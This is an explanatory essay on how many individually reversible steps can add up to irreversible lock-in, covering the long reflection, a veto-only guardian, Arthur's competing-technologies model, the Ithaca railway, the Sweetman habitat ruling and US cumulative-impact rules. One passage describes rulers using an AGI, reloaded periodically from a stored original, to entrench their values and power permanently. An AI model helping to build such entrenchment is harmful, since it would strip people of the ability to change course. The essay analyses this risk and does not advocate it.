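# Cumulative lock-in from many individually reversible steps

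## The reflection period and a guardian that may only veto

The long reflection is a proposal in moral philosophy that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a very long time, at least centuries, working out what is of value before making any irreversible choice. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill brought the idea to a wide readership, Ord in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill in several interviews and then in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Such a reflection period would need protection from people who would rather not wait. One seemingly modest way to protect it is to set up a guardian, an authority whose only power is to veto irreversible acts. This mandate is flawed because a series of reversible acts can still lead to an irreversible result.

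### What the period would postpone

The case for waiting rests on the possibility that people's moral beliefs are mistaken. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects MacAskill's early statements of this case. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, a gifted and morally serious thinker who still defended slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. MacAskill thinks people today probably hold beliefs just as bad without noticing. If so, a civilisation that spread to other stars now would take its mistakes along, so it would do better to find them first.

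No one knows how long that would take. MacAskill spoke of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years in one interview and of perhaps a million years in another. In the book the figure is "many centuries", according to the extracts in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* by the economist Robin Hanson (2022). These figures are illustrations, supported by a comparison with how long civilisation may last. If it may last a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001 per cent of that time, and MacAskill likens the wait to the few minutes a person ought to spend on choosing a career.

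Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2021) summarises Ord's view that humanity has stood on a "precipice" since 1945 and faces about a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century. The reflection period comes after that risk has fallen very low. Ord writes, in a passage quoted at the head of the blog essay *For A Deep Reflection*, that humanity would then have "room to breathe". He asks for enough confidence in the broad shape of the goal before each bold action that could plausibly fix large parts of the future. This caution applies to single actions, and he does not want everyone to finish the whole inquiry before anyone moves.

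Settling other star systems is the standard example of what to put off, along with any step that makes one set of values permanent. MacAskill would also put off telling obedient AI systems that run the economy to find out what is right and then do it. He calls this reckless, though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, he would also delay large-scale extraction of resources inside the solar system, because a country that seized them could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting superiority without military action.

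Much else would go on as before. MacAskill wants people to fix poverty before the reflection period and, during it, to gain knowledge, intelligence, empathy and the habit of cooperating, since almost any moral view counts these as improvements. For everything else, his rule is to lock in as little as possible.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill's book defines value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist "for an extremely long time". Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes the phrase and gives the founding of a world government as an example. This is awkward for the reflection period, because a ten-thousand-year ban on leaving Earth for the stars would need an enforcer, and one with authority over everyone on Earth for that long would look a lot like a world government.

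MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Ord noticed the same tension, since protecting humanity's future means committing to avoid catastrophe, and that commitment also closes some options. He suggests a softer commitment that later generations could overturn only with great difficulty, much as constitutions set a high bar for amendment.

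Stocker argues that removing the risk of nuclear war before the period begins might require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create such an order is exactly the sort of decision the period is meant to postpone. He sees a similar problem in keeping the period going. If the first group to reach the galaxy gains enormously, some group will be tempted to break the wait, and once everybody expects that, everybody else no longer has a reason to wait. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep people in line. His first argument is hard to answer, but the second concludes too much, since an enforcer might remove the gain from going first (by watching launch sites, for instance) without controlling much else. Hanson similarly fears that any central power strong enough to run the period would itself freeze values.

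Two proposals would partly avoid lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, say, twenty years unless they are reauthorised. He cites Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began under interim agreements, opened talks on definitive ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped win over countries other than the United States.

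Expiry dates ease the fear of a permanent ruler, but they are poorly suited to a very long reflection period. A guardian with a twenty-year term would need 500 consecutive renewals to last 10,000 years. If each renewal had a 99 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the guardian would have less than a one per cent chance of lasting that long.

### Why a bare veto attracts people

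Another way to soften the paradox is to limit the enforcer's role as much as possible. MacAskill left the design of the reflection period open and told his interviewers he would like to see more work on it. One possible design is a guardian that may only veto, which is about the smallest role that could enforce the period.

Part of its appeal is that people could go on marrying, trading, voting, worshipping and inventing without asking the guardian, because almost everything they do in a normal year can be undone. Stocker complains that hundreds of generations would have to give up gains for descendants further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are. That complaint is weaker if they give up only a short list of permanent acts.

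The mandate also requires little agreement about values. People who think humanity should fill the galaxy and people who think it should stay at home can both accept that nobody should settle the matter this century. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act, in part, as humanity's legislator without the consent of the living. He also argues that promoting open-minded and exploratory values differs from tolerating people whose views are closed and cautious. A guardian that can only veto has no programme of moral improvement, so a closed community may stay closed. But Schliesser's objection about consent still applies, because somebody has to appoint the guardian and decide what counts as irreversible.

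An office that can only veto also has few means of turning into the world government that critics fear, because it cannot tax, conscript or command. The blog essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* takes a similar design from a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander. In a world of many small, very different nations, one global body may override their sovereignty only to make sure that anyone who wants to leave a society can. Limiting the body to this job lets the nations stay different.

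Wrong refusals are also easier to correct than wrong approvals. A refused applicant can come back in fifty years with a better argument, but nobody can undo an irreversible act. Still, people live and die during the delay and some opportunities expire, so doing nothing can also be irreversible, and a guardian that may only veto cannot make anyone act.

MacAskill proposes more than a veto. In the extracts Hanson quotes, he writes that "an entirely laissez-faire approach would not be possible", because cultural competition would otherwise decide how the future goes. He suggests international norms to keep any single country from becoming too populous, much as anti-trust law keeps one firm from dominating a market. A veto on irreversible acts could not prevent this kind of dominance, because a country gains it through millions of births and border crossings, no one of which would be seen as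 fixing the future.

### Lock-in without an irreversible act

How much a veto can miss depends on what lock-in is. Ord describes it as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording, because "impossible" raises the question of who is supposed to be trying. If a society's rulers could change it but somebody designed them not to want to, is change possible? They define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if two things hold:

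- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities still have more than a trivial probability.

The probabilities are those an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations. This observer knows far more than anyone alive but still treats things like the weather as random. Human extinction is a lock-in under this definition, and so is a case in which many independent groups send settlers off in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them again. Its authors admit that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

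MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but prefers another term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests a trap with no exit, while he worries most about cases where powerful people could change course but never do. The term also suggests a state that stays the same. If either the United States or China became dominant after the arrival of superintelligent AI, the regime might change a great deal over the following centuries, and it could still matter enormously which country it had been. He therefore uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have gone otherwise and that last for a good part of civilisation's whole span. He adds that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and other path-dependence, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

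This is a problem for a guardian that can only veto, because it needs a moment to act, and lock-in defined in terms of shrinking uncertainty may not have one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a ruling group might secure enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to extend it to a few hundred years, becoming surer of its values as it goes. The values could end up highly stable without any sharp point at which lock-in happened.

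Suppose humanity has agreed to leave open whether people should live on Mars permanently, and has appointed a guardian to keep that question open. An applicant asks to build a research town for 5,000 people, and the guardian checks whether anyone could undo it. Ships can bring home 10,000 people each time the planets line up, about every 26 months, so one trip would empty the town, and the guardian approves. Over the next century, thirty-nine more applicants each ask to build a town of the same size. The guardian checks each request in the same way, finds that one trip would empty that town, and approves them all.

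Mars now has 200,000 inhabitants. Bringing them home would take twenty trips and more than 43 years. Children would be born there in the meantime, and by the end many residents would have no other home. Nobody decided that people should live on Mars permanently. If the imagined observer put the chance of permanent settlement at 50 per cent before the first town and 98 per cent after the last, that rise is lock-in by the definition above. But each approval added only 1.2 percentage points on average, which nobody would call significant.

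Each town was a reversible step, since people could have undone it at acceptable cost if it had been the only one. The forty together are jointly irreversible, because nobody can now restore the starting state at acceptable cost. This is usually called salami-slicing, which means reaching by many small steps a result that others would have stopped if someone had attempted it all at once. A single request to send 200,000 permanent settlers would have been vetoed on the first day. The term often implies a schemer who keeps the steps small on purpose, but the result doesn't require one, and the forty applicants may never have heard of each other.

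Three kinds of series of steps put the reflection period most at risk. The first is resource capture, in which many small claims to land, orbits or materials add up to control of the whole. The second is institutional drift, in which lawful changes to courts, election rules or public bodies keep the constitution in place but make it very hard to remove those in power. The third is growth in the number of digital minds, which run on computers and may have interests that count morally. MacAskill expects most future beings to be artificial, with preferences that somebody chose for them, so a digital population that grows one copy at a time could eventually outweigh everyone else in any vote or moral calculation.

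In each case, the guardian must ask whether it can recognize the series when requests arrive singly, from different people, over decades, and whether it may stop the series if it does. A guardian that kept careful records might well notice the trend by the thirtieth town on Mars. But its mandate lets it refuse only irreversible acts, and the thirtieth town, taken alone, is no more irreversible than the first.

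## Why reversible steps can add up to an irreversible result

An easy answer to the Mars example is that nothing has been lost, because if people can empty any one of the forty towns, they can empty all of them one at a time, starting with the fortieth.

In some settings, a sequence of reversible steps can be reversed by undoing the steps from last to first. Let s₀ be the starting state and sₙ the state after n steps, so that step i takes the world from sᵢ₋₁ to sᵢ. Step i is reversible if there is an undo, uᵢ, that takes the world from sᵢ back to sᵢ₋₁. Carrying out uₙ returns the world to sₙ₋₁, where uₙ₋₁ starts, and carrying out the rest in order, down to u₁, returns it to s₀. This works for any number of steps. For example, a word processor that keeps its full editing history can take a document back through ten thousand changes to a blank page.

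Outside a computer, the proof can fail because the guardian checked uᵢ only once, when step i was the newest step, and asked whether that one undo was possible at acceptable cost. The proof requires uᵢ to work later, after people have already paid to undo every step since. So it holds only if each undo is still available when its turn comes, still affordable on top of all the others, and still wanted by somebody who can carry it out. The notation obscures these conditions because it represents sᵢ as a state people can return to. A real state of the world includes the date, the money in the treasury and the people alive at the time, and no undo brings those back.

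### Five ways the undoing fails

In the simplest case, a series of reversible steps becomes irreversible because the costs of undoing them add up. Suppose a country would pay at most 100 million euros to get back to where it started, and each step costs 8 million to undo. Undoing twelve steps costs 96 million, and undoing thirteen costs 104 million. The thirteenth step is therefore the point of no return. It makes the series jointly irreversible, although it costs no more to undo than the first. Undoing steps in bulk may be cheaper, which would move the point of no return to a later step, as would a bigger budget.

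A long series of reversible steps can lock in a result, but it doesn't always. Railway gauges, the distances between the rails, provide an example of each outcome. The economic historian Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, so each region's network grew around whatever gauge had come first. Spain ended up with a different gauge from France. The mismatch became more expensive as Spain's economy became more integrated with the rest of the European Union, but by then conversion would have cost an estimated 5 billion dollars, and Spain kept its gauge. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s but settled on one fairly quickly once demand for long-distance traffic grew, because the railways merged into larger systems or cooperated.

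Small chances of failure also add up. If each undo has a 99 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, then the chance that 100 undos all work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance that every undo so far has worked drops below half at the sixty-ninth. If the undos have to go in order, one failure blocks all the later ones, and on average people would get through about 63 of the 100. If every undo instead relied on the same thing, such as one court staying open, they would tend to work or fail together, and the chance that all of them worked could be as high as 99 per cent.

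The option to reverse a step can also expire. Suppose a town sells a plot of its common land to a builder every January and keeps the right to buy each plot back and clear it within ten years. Clearing a plot takes six months, and the town must start with the newest because it blocks the only track to the older ones. After seven sales, the town could still clear every plot in three and a half years, six months before its right to the first plot expires. After eight sales, clearing them all would take four years and finish a year too late. All eight rights are still valid on the day of the eighth sale, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find no problem.

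Steps can also change who decides whether to undo them. Suppose 700 of a town's 1,000 voters would vote to remove any new housing estate, and each estate brings in 50 voters who want to keep them all. After the first estate, removal would win by 700 votes to 350. After the ninth, it would lose by 750 to 700, even though nobody has changed their mind.

A step can also become permanent because people stop wanting to reverse it. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines people who can edit their own preferences and choose one that protects itself, such as a wish to obey a certain religious teacher and to keep that wish. They could reverse the edit at any time but never would. This failure is harder to judge than a missed deadline, because a reflection period is supposed to change people's minds. The newcomers may be right about the housing estates, so a guardian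 cannot count every lost wish to reverse a step as damage.

Finally, the steps may change one another's effects. A lake can absorb the waste from one sewage outfall, and the council could later close that outfall. With a dozen more outfalls, a highway and some fields, the lake may fill with algae, although nobody decided that it should. The harm each step does depends on how many came before it. Economists have worked out the same effect for markets.

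### Arthur's two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur asked how small events that nobody would think worth recording could determine which of two technologies takes over a market. He set out a model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and the model became famous through *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

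Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, each when their old machine wears out. They can't wait, so each of them picks the technology that pays them more on that day and keeps it. There are two kinds of people in equal numbers. One kind has a natural taste for A and the other for B, and an observer cannot predict which kind will turn up next. Both technologies improve with use, which economists call increasing returns. Puffert illustrates this with payoffs of 10 for the technology a person favours and 8 for the other, each rising by 0.1 for every earlier adopter. A steeper rise of 0.4 keeps the arithmetic short:

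| Who is choosing | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who favours A | 10 + 0.4 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.4 × earlier adopters of B |
| Someone who favours B | 8 + 0.4 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.4 × earlier adopters of B |

A person who favours B gets 2 extra from following their own taste and gives up 0.4 for each adopter by which A is ahead. At a lead of five, the two amounts cancel. If people who are indifferent go with the leader, then from that moment everybody who arrives chooses A, whatever they would have liked, and A's lead can only grow. The same happens for B when it is five ahead. (With Puffert's slower rise the critical lead is 20.)

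Until then the lead is a random walk, going up by one or down by one with equal chance. It resembles an old problem called gambler's ruin, a link that *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also draws, in which two gamblers with five coins each bet one coin per toss until one of them has all ten. Let T(d) be the expected number of further adoptions when the lead is d. One more person adopts, and the lead becomes d + 1 or d − 1, so

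T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1), with T(5) = T(−5) = 0.

The solution is T(d) = 25 − d², so from a level start (d = 0) it takes 25 adoptions on average for one technology to capture the market permanently. There is a one in sixteen chance that it takes only five.

When A leads by d adoptions, its chance of winning is (5 + d)/10. This starts at 50 per cent, and every adoption, including the last, moves it by ten percentage points. Nobody in the model returns a machine, but the next adopter of the other kind cancels the last change in the lead. Even when A is four ahead, B has a one in five chance of drawing level before A wins. If the next adopter also chooses A, the lead reaches five and B can no longer catch up.

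The subsidy needed to escape lock-in grows with A's lead. When the lead reaches five, a small subsidy to buyers of B would keep people who favour B buying it. When A is 15 ahead, those people would need more than 4 each to choose B, and people who favour A would need more than 8. At 105 ahead, the figures are 40 and 44. This is why Arthur says that small taxes and subsidies stop working once a technology has locked in.

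Lock-in depends on increasing returns. If a technology gets worse as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, then a lead pushes people towards the technology that is behind. A lead that reaches the barrier at five shrinks again, and the market ends up split roughly in half regardless of the order in which the early adopters arrived. Many long series of steps will correct themselves in this way. The risk of lock-in is in series where each step makes another step of the same kind more attractive.

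### Whether harmful lock-in is rare

Arthur also gave an example in which everyone has the same tastes and the market still ends up with the worse technology. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and 1 more after every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 at first and 3 more after every ten. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. If they had all chosen B, it would have been worth as much as A after thirty adoptions, and after ninety it would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A.

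In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied that outcomes like this should be rare. If nobody knows the numbers, they argue, choosing A was the best anyone could do at the time, and it looks like a mistake only in hindsight. If the buyers know the numbers and expect plenty of other buyers, they will choose B from the start. If only a few people know, those few can profit by buying the rights to B, selling it below cost to early adopters and recovering the loss later. A harmful and avoidable lock-in therefore requires someone who knows enough to see the mistake but fails to profit from correcting it, which they consider a very restrictive condition.

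Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the favourite examples. They found that Sony's Betamax video recorder, which many people believed was better than VHS and lost anyway, was technically very similar to it apart from the size of the cassette. Sony's was the size of a paperback, and the larger VHS cassette held more tape. When RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the United States in 1977, Betamax could record only two hours. VHS was outselling it within months, so buyers seem to have got what they wanted.

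The economic historian Paul David, who made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in, answered the critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000). He objects that they count lock-in as serious only if people would gain by leaving it even after paying every cost of leaving. Rational people would soon leave such a state, so it is rare. He and Arthur use the word for a system that has entered a region it cannot leave without a push from outside. David adds that a high cost of escape doesn't excuse the outcome, because people might have avoided that cost by choosing differently earlier. His example is the millennium bug, which forced programmers to repair huge amounts of old code that stored dates badly, though a different format might have been trivial to modify.

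Puffert describes a case that is harder for the critics to dismiss. Britain's railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. In research Puffert cites, the historian Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent on the investment. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and the rules required the railways to carry them at set rates or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Britain switched to modern wagons only after the state had nationalised both the railways and the collieries. Puffert concedes that the case may still fail the critics' strictest test, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules sooner.

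Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about video recorders, and probably about many consumer goods. Their argument applies poorly to a reflection period, because it assumes that somebody knows which option is better and that an owner can collect the future gains. People would be reflecting precisely because they don't know which option is better, and nobody owns the future gains from an independent court or an unsettled planet. A guardian also has a different concern from an economist, since it would want to keep the choice between A and B open even if the two were equally good as far as anyone could tell, in case people later found out that they were not.

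David's policy advice resembles a small-scale reflection period. He recommends "preserving open options for a longer period than impatient market agents would wish", so that people can learn more before they commit. He expects waiting to have drawbacks, which he would weigh against the value of the information likely to arrive.

### The Ithaca railway

In Arthur's model, people choose between two new things. A series of choices can also remove something everyone took for granted. The economist Alfred Kahn described this in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", after watching passenger trains disappear from Ithaca, New York, where he taught at Cornell.

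The train was the only way to reach Ithaca in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus on good days and took the train only on bad ones. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the railway couldn't cover its costs this way and ended the service in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had been travelling by other means.

Each trip by car was easy to reverse, since the driver could take the train the following week. That assumed the train would still be running. Kahn argued that whenever people choose one option over another, assuming both will remain available, they also cast a small vote for eliminating the one they didn't choose. Travellers decided one trip at a time, but the railway had to make a single decision about the whole service, based only on their ticket purchases.

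To test whether something had gone wrong, Kahn proposed asking each traveller how much they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. Suppose the service cost 150,000 dollars a year, and 10,000 people would each have pledged 20 dollars but spent only 12 on tickets. Ticket sales brought in 120,000 dollars, so the trains stopped, although the pledges would have come to 200,000. Everybody in this example acted sensibly, yet they lost a service they would gladly have paid for.

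Kahn relied on his own introspection to claim that the pledges would have exceeded the fares. Nobody collected any pledges, and people often say they would pay more for a service than they actually do. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why the railway didn't simply sell annual passes. Perhaps they would have cost too much to organise, or perhaps there wasn't enough demand. The story is good evidence that small choices can remove an option that none of the people choosing meant to remove, but weaker evidence that the result was a mistake.

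A veto would have come too late in Ithaca. The only act a guardian could plausibly have stopped was the closure of the train service, which came after thousands of trips by car. Blocking it would have meant ordering a company to run trains at a loss, which goes beyond a veto-only mandate. The guardian might not even have counted the closure as irreversible, since somebody could have started the trains again.

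### From ten years in power to permanence

Nobody in Ithaca was trying to get rid of the trains. The problem is worse when the people who benefit from each step can use it to prepare the next.

MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to leave a planet without falling back. In his example, the leaders of a world government make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will stay for another twenty, and use the twenty to secure another forty. If each period is twice as long as the one before, ten periods add up to 10,230 years.

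The leaders' chance of keeping power through each period matters as much as the period's length. If they have a 95 per cent chance each time, they have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through all ten periods, and this overall chance approaches zero as more periods are added. If the risk of failure instead halves each period, from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, they have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing power. The argument for permanence therefore depends on the risk of failure falling quickly enough from one period to the next.

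MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make rulers better at keeping their values in place. In the past, rulers died and their heirs wanted other things. Rebels, foreign armies and new inventions brought down many of the other regimes. He expects technology to weaken each of these threats. Rulers might live indefinitely or design successors who share their values. They might also have an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do more or less any intellectual work, enforce a constitution. They would store copies of it in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from its goals. He thinks this last arrangement could keep values in place indefinitely.

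No mechanism for permanent rule exists yet, but MacAskill says the point of no return may come much earlier than the mechanism does. Suppose it becomes available in year 25. Leaders who secured their first ten years in power, and used them to secure the next twenty, are still in office and can switch it on. Whether they would get that chance was mostly settled by year 10, and perhaps on the day they took office, when nobody could rule permanently. Removing them in year 12 might have taken a war, which few people would accept.

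A guardian watching for irreversible acts would first see a government that was secure in power for the next decade, which is not unusual, and later one that was secure for the next twenty years. It would see nothing it could veto until year 25, and it would then have to enforce the veto against leaders who had spent those 25 years preparing.

MacAskill thinks it is likely that someone could reach this escape velocity today. That judgement is about future technology and has only limited historical support. Many rulers have secured ten years and then failed to get the next twenty, and he accepts that societies have been in constant flux so far. His closest historical example is the founders of the United States, who wrote liberal values into a constitution. Those values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years. He raises the possibility that the United States will develop superintelligent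 AI first and build AI-enforced institutions on the same values. The founders would then have steered the very long run without owning any of the technology that made it possible.

MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* that entrenchment can become deeper as well as longer. The whole world might agree to a few minimal norms, and those norms might lead step by step to much more thorough lock-in, even if nobody planned it.

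The same process could build a reflection period. MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI might pause its most advanced work for one month, which is far easier to agree to than a pause of decades. Its leaders might then decide they needed another month, and later a few more. Similarly, a month-long convention of all countries could write a temporary constitution that lasted one year, after which they would negotiate again. Each decision would be small, and people would make it with more knowledge than they had at the start.

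The pause lapses at the end of each period unless people renew it, whereas the world government's leaders spend each period making it harder for anyone to refuse them the next one. That difference might shrink over a very long pause. By the hundredth renewal, companies and ministries would have organised themselves around the pause, many jobs would depend on it, and ending it could be far harder than after the first month.

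## The Galway road case: small losses of protected habitat

A guardian that may veto irreversible acts has to decide whether some are too small to veto. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered that question in April 2013 in *Sweetman v An Bord Pleanála*, a case about a road in the west of Ireland.

In November 2008 Ireland's planning board, An Bord Pleanála, approved part of a bypass around the city of Galway. *Habitat questions referred to Europe*, in The Irish Times, puts the project's cost at 317 million euros. The route crossed Lough Corrib, a large site protected under the European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992. Part of the site is limestone pavement, bare rock with deep cracks where unusual plants grow. The directive lists it as a priority habitat, meaning one in danger of disappearing.

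According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 11 April 2013* (2013), the road would have permanently destroyed about 1.47 hectares of pavement. This was about half of one per cent of the 270 hectares in the whole site, but 1.7 per cent of the 85 hectares in the part the road would cross, which the board's inspector had described as a distinct area. The board accepted that the road would have a "localised severe impact" but concluded that it would not harm the integrity of the site.

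This reasoning would justify the next road just as well. Suppose the board approved any road that took less than 1 per cent of the remaining pavement, and every road took 1.47 hectares. It would approve 84 roads in a row, allowing the loss of 123 hectares, before it refused one. Peter Sweetman, an environmental campaigner, challenged the approval in the Irish courts. His barrister compared the decision to letting someone destroy a tenth of Ireland's early stained glass because the country had a lot of it, according to the Galway Advertiser's *Planning board felt city bypass would not affect integrity of SAC*.

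Sweetman lost in the High Court and appealed to the Supreme Court, which asked the CJEU how to tell when a project harms a site's integrity. The Irish government and the European Commission agreed with Sweetman and argued that permanent damage of this kind always harms a site's integrity. The planning board, the two Galway councils and the United Kingdom argued that a site can be damaged without losing its integrity.

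### How Article 6(3) works

Article 6(3) of the directive applies to any plan or project that is not part of managing the site. The authority first asks whether the project is likely to have a significant effect, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". The CJEU treats an effect as significant if it is likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives. If a significant effect is likely, the authority must assess what the project would do to the site, and the assessment may not have gaps. The authority may approve the project only if it is certain, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that the site's integrity will not suffer lasting harm.

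This puts the burden of proof on the developer. An opponent does not have to show that the project will do damage, because a reasonable doubt is enough to stop it.

The words "in combination" matter most when each project is harmless alone. Suppose a protected fen needs 100 litres of water a second from a stream that carries 130, and farms upstream apply one after another for licences to take 4 litres each. An authority that judged each licence alone would find that it left the fen 126 litres and would approve them all, so thirty farms would leave the fen with 10 litres. An authority that judged the licences in combination would approve the first seven, leaving 102 litres, and refuse the eighth because it would leave only 98. The authority could withdraw any of these licences later, so the duty covers reversible steps as well as permanent ones.

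The eighth farm has a fair complaint, since it asked for no more water than the first. The rule protects the fen, but it gives all the spare water to the farms that applied early.

The example also depends on the fen's needs staying fixed at 100 litres. If the authority compared each licence with the stream's flow on the day of the application, every earlier loss would become part of the baseline and the next 4 litres would look small again. The directive makes this harder because it counts a habitat's condition as favourable only if, among other things, the area it covers is "stable or increasing".

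### Death by a thousand cuts

Before the judges decided, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston gave the CJEU her independent opinion. She accepted that the law should ignore trivial effects, because assessing every project with any effect at all would be "legislative overkill". She also accepted repairable damage, such as a pipeline trench across the corner of a site. But she argued that permanently destroying part of the habitat that a site exists to protect is harmful by definition.

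One of her reasons was that a looser reading would expose sites to what the Commission called "death by a thousand cuts", in which an authority allows several modest projects on the same site and together they use up the habitat. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Habitats* (2012), a commentary on her opinion, used the phrase as its headline.

The CJEU reached the same result without using the phrase. It held that a site keeps its integrity only if the features that led to its protection will last. A project therefore harms the site if it causes the lasting and irreparable loss of "the whole or part" of a priority habitat that the site was protected to conserve. The judges set no minimum size for "part". They added that limestone pavement cannot be replaced once destroyed, so the board could not approve the road under Article 6(3).

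Under Article 6(4), an authority may still approve a harmful project if there is no alternative, "imperative reasons of overriding public interest" require it, and the state takes every compensatory measure needed to keep the European network of protected sites coherent. For priority habitats, the reasons must concern human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, unless the state first obtains the Commission's opinion on other reasons. The Irish Times' *European court ruling on Galway bypass welcomed by An Taisce* reported that the politician Éamon Ó Cuív urged the government to use this exception for the bypass.

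The exception is available only after an assessment has found harm, so the state has to admit the damage before it can argue that the road is worth it. The planning board had avoided that argument by ruling that the damage did not affect the site's integrity.

### The American rule on cumulative impact

The United States adopted a weaker rule about cumulative damage much earlier. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they build, fund or approve, but it does not require them to reject harmful ones.

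In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, defined a cumulative impact as the effect of a project added to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out. Under this definition, such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

The definition lasted 42 years, until the first Trump administration deleted it in 2020. The Biden administration restored the duty to consider cumulative effects in 2022, but the second Trump administration rescinded all of the Council's NEPA regulations in April 2025 (Sive, Paget & Riesel, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Federal Agency Review Under NEPA*).

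The next month the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. Opponents wanted the federal board that approved the railway to study the extra drilling and refining as well. The justices ruled 8–0 that the board did not have to. An environmental impact statement "need not address the effects of separate projects", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds Broad Agency Discretion* (2025). Pacific Legal Foundation's *Environmental law in the 2024-25 Supreme Court term* quotes the exception, for projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place". Three of the eight justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

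The case concerned the effects one railway would have elsewhere, not the combined effects of many small projects on one place, but the ruling's wording is broad. If twenty developers each fill a corner of one marsh over twenty years, their projects are separate, and an agency that reviewed one and ignored the other nineteen would now have a good defence in court, though it could still choose to consider them. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, described "substantial uncertainty" for environmental reviews.

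In January 2026 the Council finalized its repeal. The country therefore has no government-wide definition of cumulative impact, and each agency follows its own procedures.

### Salt marshes before and after protection

Measurements of salt marsh on the north-eastern coast of the United States give some idea of whether legal protection stops gradual loss. In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist Odum (1982) applied Kahn's idea about small decisions to this coast. He wrote that almost 50 per cent of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970, though nobody had planned it. People converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and the public was never asked whether to preserve the marshes. Odum thought it would probably have said yes.

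Odum was right that the marsh shrank piece by piece, but he gives no source for his figure, which is probably too high. *100 Years of Estuarine Marsh Trends in Massachusetts (1893 to 1995)* (Carlisle, Tiner and colleagues, 2005) compared old maps and aerial photographs of Boston Harbor, Cape Cod and the nearby islands. It found about 22,000 acres of marsh in 1952 and 19,460 in 1971, a loss of 12 per cent. Boston Harbor alone lost 28 per cent. For Connecticut, *Status and Trends of Wetlands in the Long Island Sound Area* (Basso, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) estimated a loss of 27 per cent over roughly 130 years.

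In the Massachusetts study area, the losses then slowed sharply. The area had a net loss of 2,539 acres in the 19 years to 1971, or about 134 acres a year, and 458 acres in the next 24 years, or about 19 a year. (The study gives 43 and 8 acres a year, apparently because it divided both totals by the 59 years of an earlier period.) Boston Harbor lost 672 acres of marsh to development in the 19 years to 1971 and 46 in the next 24 years.

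Carlisle and colleagues point out that the slowdown coincided with new laws protecting wetlands. They also note that much of Boston Harbor's marsh was gone by then, so developers had less left to fill.

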